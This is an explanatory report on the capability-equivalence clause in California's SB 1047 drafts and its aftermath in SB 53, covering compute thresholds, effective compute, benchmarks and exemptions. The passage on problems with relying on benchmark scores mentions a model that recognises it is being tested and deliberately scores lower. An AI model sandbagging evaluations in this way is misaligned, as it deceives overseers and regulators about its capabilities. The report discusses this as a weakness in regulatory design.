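# Capability-equivalence clauses in California's frontier AI bills, from SB 1047 to SB 53

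## Why a law would count computing power, and why it might add a performance test

California's Legislature has twice passed a bill aimed at the developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, Senate Bill (SB) 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. Both bills define the models they cover mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used to make them, with a threshold of 10^26, a one followed by twenty-six zeros. Early drafts of SB 1047 also covered a model made with fewer operations if one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model above the threshold. The bills don't name this second test, but "capability-equivalence clause" is a fair description. In June 2024, the Assembly replaced the clause with a $100 million cost test.

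### What the bills count

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer processes data and adjusts the parameters to improve the model's output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Floating point is a computer's version of scientific notation. The bills count "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot lower its count by switching to whole-number arithmetic.

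The count is a total, like the miles on an odometer, but people often confuse it with a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of one NVIDIA A100, a chip widely used for AI, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second. Over a week, that comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At the same rate, 10^26 FLOP would take about 10,000 such chips running for a year, and in practice more, since chips do not run at their rated maximum throughout training. Even the law firm Covington, summarizing the final SB 1047 on its blog Inside Global Tech, gave the threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", which would describe the speed of a computer far faster than any that exists.

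Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The threshold in the California bills, 10^26 FLOP, is about five times that. A 2024 copy of Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, from when SB 1047 was before the Legislature, lists no known model above the threshold. It adds that the top models would probably cross it in 2024 or 2025 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 FLOP run would cost roughly $70 million, assuming cheap chip rental and excluding salaries and all the computing a developer does besides the final large run.

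### Where 10^26 came from

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023. The order required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to report to the government on their training plans, how they secured the finished models, and the results of their tests for dangerous uses. It defined these models largely by what they could do (Federal Register, 2023). A model qualified if it performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The definition did not specify a test or a score. For the reporting rule, the order required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions and update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained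 primarily on biological sequence data.

The number was therefore a stopgap for a definition based on performance. President Trump removed it from federal policy when he revoked the order on January 20, 2025. His Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 instead directs agencies to identify "covered frontier models" through classified benchmarking of their cyber capabilities, as part of a voluntary review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By then, California had written the 10^26 figure into its statutes.

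Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, gave his own reason for setting the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. He is quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on April 2, 2024. He wrote that the largest models so far had taken only about 10^25 FLOP, and that safety tests had found warning signs in them but no hazardous capabilities. Substantially larger models might therefore have such capabilities, so it was prudent to start testing at that size. This was a good reason to test the next size up from GPT-4 and its rivals in early 2024, but it gave no particular reason to think that 10^26 would still be the right threshold once developers could build equally capable models with less computing power.

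### What a count offers a legislator

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, describes a regulatory threshold as a simple rule that compares a quantity with a value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. According to the report, a useful threshold is a compromise between what ought to trigger scrutiny and what can be measured, and training compute is very easy to measure.

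A developer can calculate the computing power needed to train a model in advance, from the model's design and the amount of training data, and runs that cost tens of millions of dollars are planned anyway. This mattered for SB 1047 because its duties began before training, when there was no model to examine. Outsiders can check the figure too. Heim and Koessler point out that a company renting out computers can verify how much a customer used without learning what the customer built. Computing power also tracks spending, so a high enough threshold leaves out university laboratories and small firms.

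A limit based on computing power is also hard to cheat, because with a given set of methods, a developer who trains with less compute gets a worse model. With a performance test, a developer could lower the score on purpose while leaving the model's useful abilities more or less intact.

Compute is more loosely connected to danger, through several steps. Researchers have found that a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls in a regular way as training compute increases, a pattern known as scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater potential for harm, but none of these links is tight. Heim and Koessler, who favor compute thresholds, call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and would use it only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes much the same view.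 Wiener conceded part of this when he wrote that average performance rises predictably with compute, but performance on any individual task less predictably. The harms his bill addressed, such as help with a weapon or an attack on a power grid, depend on how well a model performs particular tasks.

### Doing the same with less

Counting compute also becomes a weaker test over time, because researchers find better model designs and training methods that let developers reach the same performance with less compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes this as an improvement in algorithmic efficiency. It cites an example from image recognition, where the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known 2012 system, fell by 97.7 percent in seven years.

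*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the idea a precise form. Take an old training method A and a new one A′. If A′ needs only C/f(C) operations to match what A achieves with C, then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain of the new method over the old. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain, so that models of equal performance count as equal. An example with round numbers:

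- Methods become three times as efficient, so 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP now does what 10^26 FLOP used to do.
- A model trained with 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP then has an effective compute of 10^26, measured against the old methods.

This model is well below the threshold if the law counts raw operations, but exactly at the threshold if it counts effective compute. The gap between the two measures can become very wide. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated that the effective compute available to the largest experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018, with a factor of 300,000 coming from additional computing and a factor of 25 from better methods.

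The efficiency gain is written as a function of compute, f(C), because it can vary with the size of the training run. An innovation that triples efficiency at 10^26 FLOP may do little at 10^21, or the reverse. To adjust the threshold for algorithmic progress, a regulator would need to know the gain at the scale the law covers, where experiments are most expensive and companies have the least reason to publish.

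Developers can also get around the count by means other than efficiency. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds two more methods: distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the output of a stronger one, and letting a finished model use more computing on each answer, which adds nothing to training compute. SB 53 closes a little of this gap by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training of a finished model) toward its total. Heim and Koessler advised against this because they thought such additions were small and impractical to track.

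Heim and Koessler describe a problem with lowering the compute threshold every few years. Lowering it at the pace of efficiency gains keeps it at a constant level of capability, but those gains, together with cheaper chips, also bring that level within reach of more and more developers. The law would then cover startups and academics whom legislators had wanted to leave alone, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Leaving it unchanged is also a problem because training runs keep growing, and Epoch AI warns that a large number of models will qualify under a fixed compute threshold. An old threshold can therefore miss a capable model that someone trained efficiently while covering large models that have become ordinary.

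### What it meant to be covered

How a law selects the models it covers matters more when it imposes heavy duties, as SB 1047 would have. Wiener wanted the bill to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from, for example, a weapon made with a model's help or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. In the drafts of spring 2024, the developer of a covered model had to decide before training whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities. If it could, it was exempt from most of the other duties under what the bill first called a "positive safety determination" and later a "limited duty exemption". Otherwise, it had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, write and follow a safety protocol, and hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained. The Attorney General could sue, and fines could reach 10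 percent of the model's development cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The version that lawmakers passed on August 29, 2024 kept the shutdown and protocol requirements, and included yearly outside audits and a duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Newsom vetoed it the next month, and much of his objection concerned how the bill selected models.

SB 53, also by Wiener, mainly requires disclosure. According to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), every developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP must publish basic information when it releases the model. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they test for and guard against catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than fifty deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.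 The law provides for reports of critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within fifteen days, and protects whistleblowers. It does not require a shutdown switch or an outside audit. Fines go up to $1 million per violation. A developer wrongly covered by the definition would lose far less than under SB 1047, which could have delayed its training run.

### Writing performance into the definition

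If computing power becomes a less reliable measure of performance over time, a drafter could try to specify performance directly. The obvious tool is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. MMLU, for example, is a widely used benchmark that tests general knowledge.

Benchmarks are difficult to use as legal tests. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in a question's wording can change a model's score considerably. Researchers also maintain several rival benchmarks for the same ability without agreeing on which is adequate; Heim and Koessler count three for mathematics. A low score does not prove that a model lacks an ability. Developers can choose favorable tests, or train a model to underperform on the tests a law uses. A model also cannot be scored until training is under way, so a duty that begins before training has to rely on a forecast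 of its performance.

Effective compute is meant to correct for progress while remaining a single number, but it brings back these difficulties. To judge whether two models have equal effective compute, someone must first choose how to measure their performance. Test loss changes smoothly and is fairly easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do in the world. Benchmark scores are a better guide, though they change erratically. An outsider would also need to know the training methods, which companies guard closely. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute highly promising for research but advise regulators not to use it for now.

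In early 2024, Wiener and his colleagues had two poor options. If the bill counted only the operations used in training, a developer would know exactly whether its model was covered, but the threshold would gradually stop identifying the models the bill was meant to cover. A performance test would keep identifying those models as methods improved, but a developer could not be sure before training, or perhaps even afterward, whether its model met the definition. They put both into the bill and defined the performance test by reference to the operation count.

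## February to May 2024: what the clause said and how a developer would have applied it

Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, and the bill was amended five times before the Senate voted on it in May. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the amended versions to March 20, April 8, April 16, April 30 and May 16. Each included some form of the capability-equivalence clause. The March version changed what the clause compared a model with, and the April 8 version corrected an error that would have made the operation count nearly useless.

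### The February definition

The bill as introduced covered a model on any of three grounds. The first was that it was trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". The second was that it could reasonably be expected to show "similar performance" on benchmarks commonly used for state-of-the-art foundation models. Industry best practices and standard-setting organizations were to determine this, but it is unclear whether they would choose the benchmarks or judge the performance. The third was that the model fell below "the relevant threshold on a specific benchmark" but was "of otherwise similar general capability".

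That last ground was sensible, because without it a developer might have escaped the bill by making its model do badly on one test. But the bill set no threshold on any benchmark, so "the relevant threshold" had nothing to refer to. *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark* (He, 2024), an analysis for POLITICO's subscribers, took it to mean the 10^26 figure. On that much broader reading, the bill covered any model below 10^26 operations with similar general capability, whatever its benchmark scores.

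The text also did not specify what "similar performance" had to be similar to. Grammatically, the phrase refers back to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. On that reading, the February clause was already a fixed-level test, set at what such a model could do. The rest of the sentence suggests a standard that changes over time, because the state of the art changes every few months and a standards body working in 2027 would choose its tests with the models of 2027 in mind. On this second reading, the clause was a frontier-relative test, which covers a model only while it performs about as well as the best current models. A model as good as the leaders of 2024 would meet that test in 2024 but probably not in 2027, after newer models had surpassed it.

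Several early readers took the frontier-relative view. In February, the law firm Benesch described the bill as focusing on large models at the current state of the art. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the definition line by line in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* (2024) and thought it clear that a model below 10^26 operations counted if it was as good as the best current models. He thought at most three existing models would qualify: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and possibly Anthropic's Claude.

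Within a few weeks of the bill's introduction, readers had put the number of existing models it would cover at zero, two, and two or three. *California's Focus on AI Development*, from MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, named GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra as the models that would meet the definition. Another reader wrote that no covered models existed yet. The difference comes from the performance test, since Epoch AI's estimate of the operations used to train GPT-4 is only a fifth of the bill's threshold.

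### The March rewrite and the misplaced date

The wording that lasted until June was longer and more precise. It covered a model trained with enough computing power that one could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". The models were to be compared on benchmarks commonly used to measure the "general performance" of state-of-the-art foundation models.

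This wording almost certainly entered the bill on March 20. The April 8 version shows the words deleted from the March text, and February's language about best practices and standard-setting organizations is not among them, so it must have been removed earlier. In its analysis of the March version, the California Senate Judiciary Committee described performance "as assessed by commonly used benchmarks", which fits the new wording better than the old.

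The March text had "in 2024" in the operation count as well as in the clause. The committee explained in a footnote that the words in the count should have been deleted during earlier amendments, and that Wiener had agreed to remove them. The April 8 version removed them from the count but kept them in the clause.

The date had a different effect in each of the two places. In the operation count, "in 2024" described when the training happened. Read literally, the count excluded a model trained with 10^27 operations in 2025, and a regulator would have had to cover that model through the performance test. Because the bill was not an urgency measure, it could not take effect before January 1, 2025, so on that reading the count would not have covered any training run begun after the bill took effect, whatever its size.

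The date in the clause applied to the comparison model, so a developer training in 2030 would still have to compare its model with one trained using more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This settled the ambiguity in the February text by making the clause a fixed-level test. Progress elsewhere in the industry could no longer move a model out of the definition, and critics soon predicted that coverage would keep growing as a result.

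| Version | Operation count | Performance test | What a model had to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Above 10^26 "in 2024" | "Similar performance" on benchmarks, or similar general capability | Unclear: a 2024 model above 10^26, or the current state of the art |
| March 20 | Above 10^26 "in 2024", by mistake | Enough compute to expect "similar or greater performance" | A 2024 model above 10^26 |
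| April 8 to May 16 | Above 10^26 in any year | As on March 20 | A 2024 model above 10^26 |

The rewrite made other changes that mattered less. It added "or greater", so a developer could no longer argue, as the February text allowed, that a far better model did not have "similar" performance. It removed the separate ground for covering a model that fell short on one benchmark. It also removed the mention of standard-setting organizations, which left nobody in charge of choosing the benchmarks.

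The reference to computing power "sufficiently large" to produce the expected performance is harder to interpret. It could be read as a minimum, though the bill gave no figure. If the amount were judged by the ordinary methods of 2024, a model would need about 10^26 operations to qualify, and the clause would cover almost no models that the 10^26 threshold didn't already cover. For the clause to cover more, a developer had to judge whether the computing power was enough given its own methods.

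The clause is therefore a test of effective compute, with 2024 methods as the baseline and a threshold of about 10^26 operations. The drafters did not use the term "effective compute", but they named benchmarks as the way to measure it.

Someone who followed the bill through summaries might have missed the fixed date. The Judiciary Committee's summary for senators described a covered model as one above 10^26 operations, or one with similar performance on common benchmarks, and mentioned no year. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page on the bill's campaign site, referred to "other models with similar capabilities", also without a date. Both descriptions fit a frontier-relative test at least as well as they fit the bill's fixed-level test.

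The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on May 21, according to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation. The bill still contained the clause, which appears in the April 16 text of the bill, officially the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The June 5 version shows the same words as deleted from the May 16 version. The wording was therefore stable enough for about eleven weeks for a developer to work out what the clause would require.

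### Planning a run of 2 × 10^25 operations

Suppose the bill had become law in its April form, and a company planned in early 2025 to train a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, about what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. At the low rental prices Heim and Koessler assume, the run would cost about $14 million. The clause mattered most for developers like this one, whose training runs fell below the threshold but were close enough that better methods might make up the difference.

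The company would first have to decide whether it was training a new model or modifying an old one. The April text exempted "derivative" models from the duties before training. Its definition included modified copies of another developer's model and did not limit how much further training the modification could involve. A developer that started from a freely available model could therefore spend 2 × 10^25 operations improving it and still have a good argument that the result was derivative. The company in this example is starting from scratch, so it cannot use that argument.

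The planned run would use a fifth of the threshold number of operations, so the company could stop here if the bill had contained only the operation count. The clause also requires it to compare a model it has not trained yet with another model that it may be unable to find.

#### Choosing the benchmarks

The April text called for benchmarks commonly used to measure general performance. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, would surely qualify. A specialist test of laboratory biology probably would not, even though help with biological weapons was one of the harms Wiener had in mind. The company would have to decide about tests that fell between these two, since the definition listed no tests and named no organization to list them.

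The developer would also have to decide how to combine the results. Suppose it expected its model to match the comparison model on three of five common benchmarks. The clause neither required a match on every benchmark nor made a match on one sufficient. The phrase "general performance" suggests an overall judgment, which is reasonable for an expert comparing two models but gives a company's lawyer little guidance.

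The problem would have become worse with time, because the drafters fixed the level of performance but not the tests. To apply the clause in 2028, someone would have had to run a 2024 model on the benchmarks common in 2028. Those tests did not exist when the model's developer built it. A small company might have had no access to the 2024 model, and the model's developer might have withdrawn it. Keeping the 2024 benchmarks would have avoided this, but an old test no longer separates models once most of them score close to full marks.

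#### Finding a 2024 model above 10^26

In the spring of 2024, while the Legislature was considering the definition, no publicly known model was large enough to serve as the comparison. He reported in March that a model above the threshold was "not believed to currently exist", and Epoch AI's 2024 list of large models included none.

The company could not safely conclude that the clause had no effect. The text compared its model with "an" artificial intelligence model trained above the threshold, without naming one. The natural reading is that this meant the performance expected from such a training run, so the comparison could be with a hypothetical model. The company would estimate how performance rose with computing power among the best-documented models of 2024 and extrapolate the trend to 10^26 operations. Two competent teams could do this and get different answers, particularly for individual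 benchmarks.

Waiting for a real example would also have caused problems. A laboratory might finish a run of more than 10^26 operations in December 2024, release the model the following year, and never publish the size of the run. Outsiders could not tell that this was a comparison model, let alone what an early version of it had scored. If a developer used 10^26 operations badly and produced a mediocre model, a literal reader might argue that the bar had fallen to that level. And since "greater than 10^26" has no upper limit, a company hoping to avoid coverage under the bill could argue for comparison with a much larger and better model. Setting the bar at what a competent run just above 10^26 would achieve avoids both results and is probably what the drafters meant, though they did not write it into the bill.

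#### Predicting the score

Mowshowitz liked that the bill's duties began before training, but asked how a developer would know at that point what its model would score. Developers usually train several much smaller models with the planned methods, measure them, and extrapolate. This predicts the loss fairly well but the score on a particular benchmark less well, as Wiener had conceded.

The answer for this company depends on whether its methods are about five times as efficient as those of 2024, because 5 × 2 × 10^25 is 10^26. If it estimates from pilot runs that they are three to six times as efficient, its effective compute is between 6 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26, a range that includes the threshold. More pilot runs might narrow the estimate, but they cost money, and the gain measured on small models may not hold for the large one.

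The standard was what "could reasonably be expected", so a company that made a careful forecast and was wrong could defend itself. But the text did not specify when to judge the expectation. A company might reasonably forecast a score well below the level that would make the model covered, train it without any of the precautions, and then find that it matches the comparison model. Anyone looking at the finished model would expect it to perform at that level. The company could argue that the model was never covered, while the Attorney General could argue that it was covered by the time of release, when further duties applied.

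#### Deciding what "similar" means

The bill gave no margin for deciding whether two models' scores were "similar", so a developer could know both scores exactly and still be unsure. Suppose that the comparison model would answer 88 percent of a benchmark's questions correctly and the company's model 85 percent. The gap is three points, but the company's model makes a quarter more mistakes, getting 15 percent wrong rather than 12. Whether the two scores are similar depends on the test and on the purpose of the comparison.

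A margin would have been easy to add for any one benchmark but difficult to set for all of them, because a three-point difference might be trivial on a noisy test and represent a year's progress on a hard one. If the bill had kept the reference to standard-setting organizations, somebody could have worked out suitable margins later. The clause that the Senate passed left that judgment to the developer, and then to a court.

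#### The cloud provider's version of the problem

The company would probably have rented its computers, and its supplier would also have had to apply the definition of a covered model. The bill imposed duties on anyone operating a "computing cluster", meaning a connected group of machines that could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations a second. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to check the customer's identity and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to use the cluster to deploy a covered model, and keep records for seven years.

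If the definition had used only a count of operations, a cluster operator could have set an alarm at 10^26. The clause left the operator without a fixed figure, because the computing power needed to train a covered model depends on the customer's methods. The smallest cluster within the definition could perform this company's 2 × 10^25 operations in a little over two days at its theoretical maximum speed. The operator would see how much computing power the customer used, but not how efficiently. A cautious operator might therefore run the checks on many customers who were far from the frontier.

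In 2024 these difficulties affected only the few developers whose models were near the capability threshold. They needed to know their duties before they could tell whether the clause covered their models. A university group training with 10^22 operations could tell without a careful forecast that its model would fall short, and a company planning to use 2 × 10^26 was covered by the operation count alone. Mowshowitz concluded that a developer far from the frontier would have almost nothing to do, which was right at the time on either reading of the clause.

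### How a covered model could escape most of the duties

The February bill required the developer of a covered model to decide, before training, whether it could make the "positive safety determination" that lifted most of the duties. To make it, the developer had to rule out that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. The developer also had to leave a margin for safety and account for later modifications, such as further training, access to tools, or the removal of safeguards.

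A hazardous capability was one that could be used to cause the bill's critical harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without access to a covered model. The definition of a covered model therefore also set the baseline for judging whether a capability was hazardous. Under the fixed-level test, a developer in 2030 would have to compare what people could do with its model to what they could do without any model at or above the 2024 level, even if dozens were on the market. Help that anyone could get from all of those models would still count as hazardous.

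The April 16 text renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". The old name suggested that a model had been certified safe, while the new one described the legal effect. The text also changed "shall" to "may", which made clear that a developer could comply with the duties instead of making the determination. To claim the exemption, a developer still had to reasonably exclude a hazardous capability.

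#### The benchmark shortcut

A developer could hardly examine a model for hazardous capabilities before training it, so the bill let the developer claim the exemption using the same benchmarks as the definition. The model qualified if it would score lower on "all" of them than either a model outside the definition that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or a model that already had an exemption.

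By April 8, the exemption also required that the developer's model have no greater general capability than the comparison model. General capability had been removed from the definition in March and was now used to limit the exemption.

The invented company would have gained little from comparing its model with an uncovered one. The clause covered a model only if it was expected to perform about as well as, or better than, a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Uncovered models fell short of that level, so a model covered by the clause could hardly score below one of them on every benchmark. The comparison would have helped mainly a developer that had used more than 10^26 operations to train a weak model.

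The company would need to point to a stronger model that already had an exemption. Suppose a large laboratory has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, tested it thoroughly, and found no hazardous capability. If the company forecasts that its own model will do worse on every relevant benchmark and be no more capable in general, it can claim the exemption before training. To do so, it sends the Frontier Model Division, a new state office, a certificate explaining its reasons under penalty of perjury. A third company with a still weaker model could rely on either of the first two.

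This could have kept a fixed-level definition tolerable as models improved. But a developer could rely on a better model only if that model had an exemption of its own, so exemptions could extend only as far as the strongest model that somebody had shown to be free of hazardous capabilities. Mowshowitz left out this condition when he remarked that a developer would count as safe as soon as somebody else had a substantially better model. If every model above a certain level could help someone make a biological weapon, none of them would have an exemption for weaker models to rely on, and newer, stronger models would make no difference.

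The requirement to score lower on all benchmarks was also strict. A model that beat the exempt model by one point in programming would not qualify for the shortcut, even if it were weaker at everything else. A company choosing its own list of relevant benchmarks would have a reason to leave out the programming test.

#### Training first and testing afterward

A developer that could not claim the exemption in advance could still train the model, but it had to take the bill's precautions and have a safety protocol that described the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. After training, it had to test the model under that protocol. If the tests let it rule out a hazardous capability, the exemption applied from then on, and the developer would send the state its reasons, methods and results within 90 days, and no later than 30 days after release. Mowshowitz stressed this option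 when he answered critics who saw the determination as a ban on training.

A company spending $14 million could have taken that option, but it would have been expensive. The bill did not scale its required precautions to the size of the run, and they included protection against "advanced persistent threats", the bill's term for sophisticated and well-funded attackers. Building the required security might well have cost more than the largest fine for a first violation, which would have been about $1.4 million if the run was the company's whole development cost apart from labor.

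Under the bill as it stood on April 8, a developer that claimed the advance exemption in good faith but turned out to be wrong was deemed to have complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. This rule did not mention developers that had wrongly decided, also in good faith, that their models were not covered. The company with the uncertain forecast would therefore have been safer declaring its model covered and claiming an exemption than deciding that the bill did not apply.

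The Judiciary Committee noted that a developer that relied on an unreasonable determination that its model was exempt would still have to meet its duties under the bill. By one account, a developer would violate the bill if it released a model after someone had already identified a risk of harm in a comparably powerful one.

### Problems with relying on the scores

Coverage and exemption used the same benchmarks, so a flaw in the tests could affect both decisions. A lower score helped the developer in both. Mowshowitz listed four ways the exemption could go wrong, and most of them also apply to the definition.

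A developer might lower its scores deliberately, for example by leaving out training data that helps with the usual tests. The shortcut could also help a developer that had done nothing dishonest. Suppose an earlier company trained its exempt model on material resembling the test questions and scored 90 percent on a benchmark instead of an honest 84. If its other scores were similarly inflated, a newcomer with an honest 87 could have the better model and still score lower on every test. Mowshowitz pointed out that the newcomer would only have to avoid gaming the tests itself.

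By April the bill included a condition on general capability, which addressed this case because the newcomer's model really was more capable. The condition worked only if someone could establish general capability without using the gamed scores, and the bill provided no other measure. An expert who used both models for a week might still have had a well-founded opinion about which was more capable.

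Mowshowitz raised the possibility that a model might also lower its own score by recognizing that it was being tested and choosing to do worse, with varying degrees of intent by its developer. This mattered less for the forecast before training, when there was no model yet, than for the tests afterward, on which an exemption could then depend, and for any comparison with a finished model whose measured scores were too low.

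The invented company might predict in good faith that its model would score lower than the exempt model on every benchmark, then find that it did better on several. The 30-day rule would deal with the legal consequences of a good-faith mistake. But the company would already have trained and stored the model without the security the bill required for a model that strong. A thief could have copied it in the meantime, and by April 8 the bill no longer required developers to report the theft of an exempt model as a safety incident.

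The fourth weakness is that, even with honest developers and accurate forecasts, the benchmarks might not measure the hazardous capabilities the bill was meant to address. A company might train a model on a large collection of virology papers that is worse than an exempt model at general knowledge, mathematics and programming, but better at explaining how to alter a virus. The model scores lower on every common benchmark and has less general capability, so it fits the terms of the shortcut. The exemption's underlying standard, that the developer could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, ought to stop the company from claiming it. Yet the text also allowed a developer to claim the exemption "if" the benchmark conditions held, and did not plainly require any further check. The definition might not have covered such a model anyway. Below 10^26 operations, the clause tested for general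 performance, and a specialized model could fall short of the 2024 level while being more dangerous than any model that met it.

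## Why critics said the clause would come to cover almost everything

A specialized model could be dangerous and still escape the clause, but most people who objected to the definition had the opposite worry. They thought it would cover too much, if not in 2024 then a few years later. Their argument has four steps:

1. The clause compares every model with what a run of more than 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024, and that level never rises.
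2. Each year, developers need fewer operations and less money to reach it.
3. Developers with smaller and smaller budgets therefore reach it.
4. In the end an ordinary new model reaches it, and its developer owes duties that Wiener meant for the largest laboratories.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee agreed with the critics that training was becoming more efficient. It presented the clause as an answer to people who feared that a threshold of 10^26 operations would be "insufficient before long". The drafters meant the clause to cover powerful models that fell below the threshold, but the critics feared it would cover harmless ones too.

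### Who made the argument

Dean Ball (2024), in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, attacked the clause in the week Wiener introduced the bill. Ball, a state and local policy analyst, noted that advocates of regulation had defended a high compute threshold as a way to exempt everyone but the largest companies. He argued that the clause undid this exemption because it applied to any model of equal performance "regardless of the compute budget", and so to startups. Open-source developers compete on efficiency, and almost every week, he wrote, one of them matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, with a small fraction of its parameters.

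The example is weaker than it looks because parameters measure the size of the finished model, while the bill counted the operations used in training. Those grow roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of data, so a model with a tenth of the parameters and ten times the data takes about as many operations to train as the larger one. Some of the small models Ball had in mind may have needed much less compute to run than larger models, but not much less to train.

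Ball made the point about cost more directly in reply to a reader who worked at a small AI company. The reader did not fear the bill, reasoning that training a covered model cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that any company with that much money could hire a compliance team. Ball answered that "it won't cost hundreds of millions of dollars in the not-so-distant future", barring a shock such as a war in Taiwan or a broad rise in energy costs. The reader's figure was already high for a run of 10^26 operations, which Heim and Koessler put at about $70 million. Even if that figure had been right, the reader's argument would hold only while covered models stayed expensive.

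Ball was writing about the February text, which did not clearly fix the bar at a 2024 level. His argument needed the bar to be fixed there, and the March rewrite did that. He also came closer than most critics to claiming that the bill would cover everything, when he wrote that one could imagine it applying to all "general-purpose" models. That remark concerned the separate ground for models of "otherwise similar general capability", which he thought might be sloppy drafting and which Wiener removed in March. By April, Ball's short case against the bill no longer mentioned equal performance. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill*, Ball (2024) objected to the guarantees developers would have to give under penalty of perjury and to the effect on open-source models.

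A reader of Mowshowitz's second long post on the bill summarized the cost argument as "It's not going to be 2024 forever," adding that the 2024 state of the art would be easier to match in later years.

The Dispatch's *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California* (2024) also warned in May of "a cascading downward effect". It argued that once one model passed the operation threshold, the bill would also cover any model that matched it on common benchmarks such as ARC, a set of school science questions, or HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage. It predicted that these would include Microsoft's small language models. The article quoted the clause without the words about 2024, so its readers could not tell that the performance standard was fixed. Still, its choice of benchmarks points to a problem that the cost argument misses. Small models can come close to large ones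 on easy tests, so if everyone had kept using those tests, the clause could have covered small models well before they matched large ones in general ability.

*Block SB 1047*, an essay published after the Senate vote in May, called the definition "a moving target" and predicted that the bill would probably cover a wide range of models in roughly four years. The forecast relied on models growing, helped by cheaper computing, so it would have applied even to a bill with no performance test. The essay cites the clause separately, as the reason a startup could not escape the bill by training more efficiently. It also describes the test as similar performance on "any" of several benchmarks, which is much broader than the actual wording about general performance. Techdirt's *SB 1047* warned that better technology and hardware could bring in smaller developers, but this warning was also about the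 bill's thresholds.

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Judiciary Committee that the thresholds would "become obsolete within a year". The coalition also called the definition both too broad and too narrow for equating a model's size with its risk. That complaint applies more to the operation count than to the clause, which the drafters added because size was an unreliable guide.

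The other objections from developers, investors and trade groups were mostly about something else:

- Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, called the definition "extremely broad". Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI laboratory Answer.AI, feared it would cover open-source models that posed little risk, but he did not argue that falling costs would bring them in. He wrote mainly about liability for general-purpose tools and the expense of compliance.
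- Neil Chilson called the clause anticompetitive, according to Mowshowitz's *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024), because it denied an efficient newcomer the advantage of lighter regulation. If that was a fault, it was one from the bill's first day, whatever happened to costs.
- Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz attacked the bill as a threat to innovation and academic research, again by Mowshowitz's account.
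- NetChoice, a trade group, complained of overbroad definitions, but its target was the definition of artificial intelligence itself.

*Thoughts on SB 1047* supported the bill but proposed removing the clause and keeping only the threshold of 10^26 operations. It argued that a simple rule would cause less fear and that developers can game benchmarks. It also argued that a threshold based only on operations would keep covered models expensive, because the number of operations a dollar buys grows considerably more slowly than algorithmic efficiency. It acknowledged that this threshold would miss a dangerous model trained with 10^25 operations, but considered the tradeoff worthwhile.

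### How fast the bar would have become cheap

Suppose that methods become g times as efficient every year. A developer who needed 10^26 operations to reach the bar in 2024 then needs, t years later,

C(t) = 10^26 / g^t

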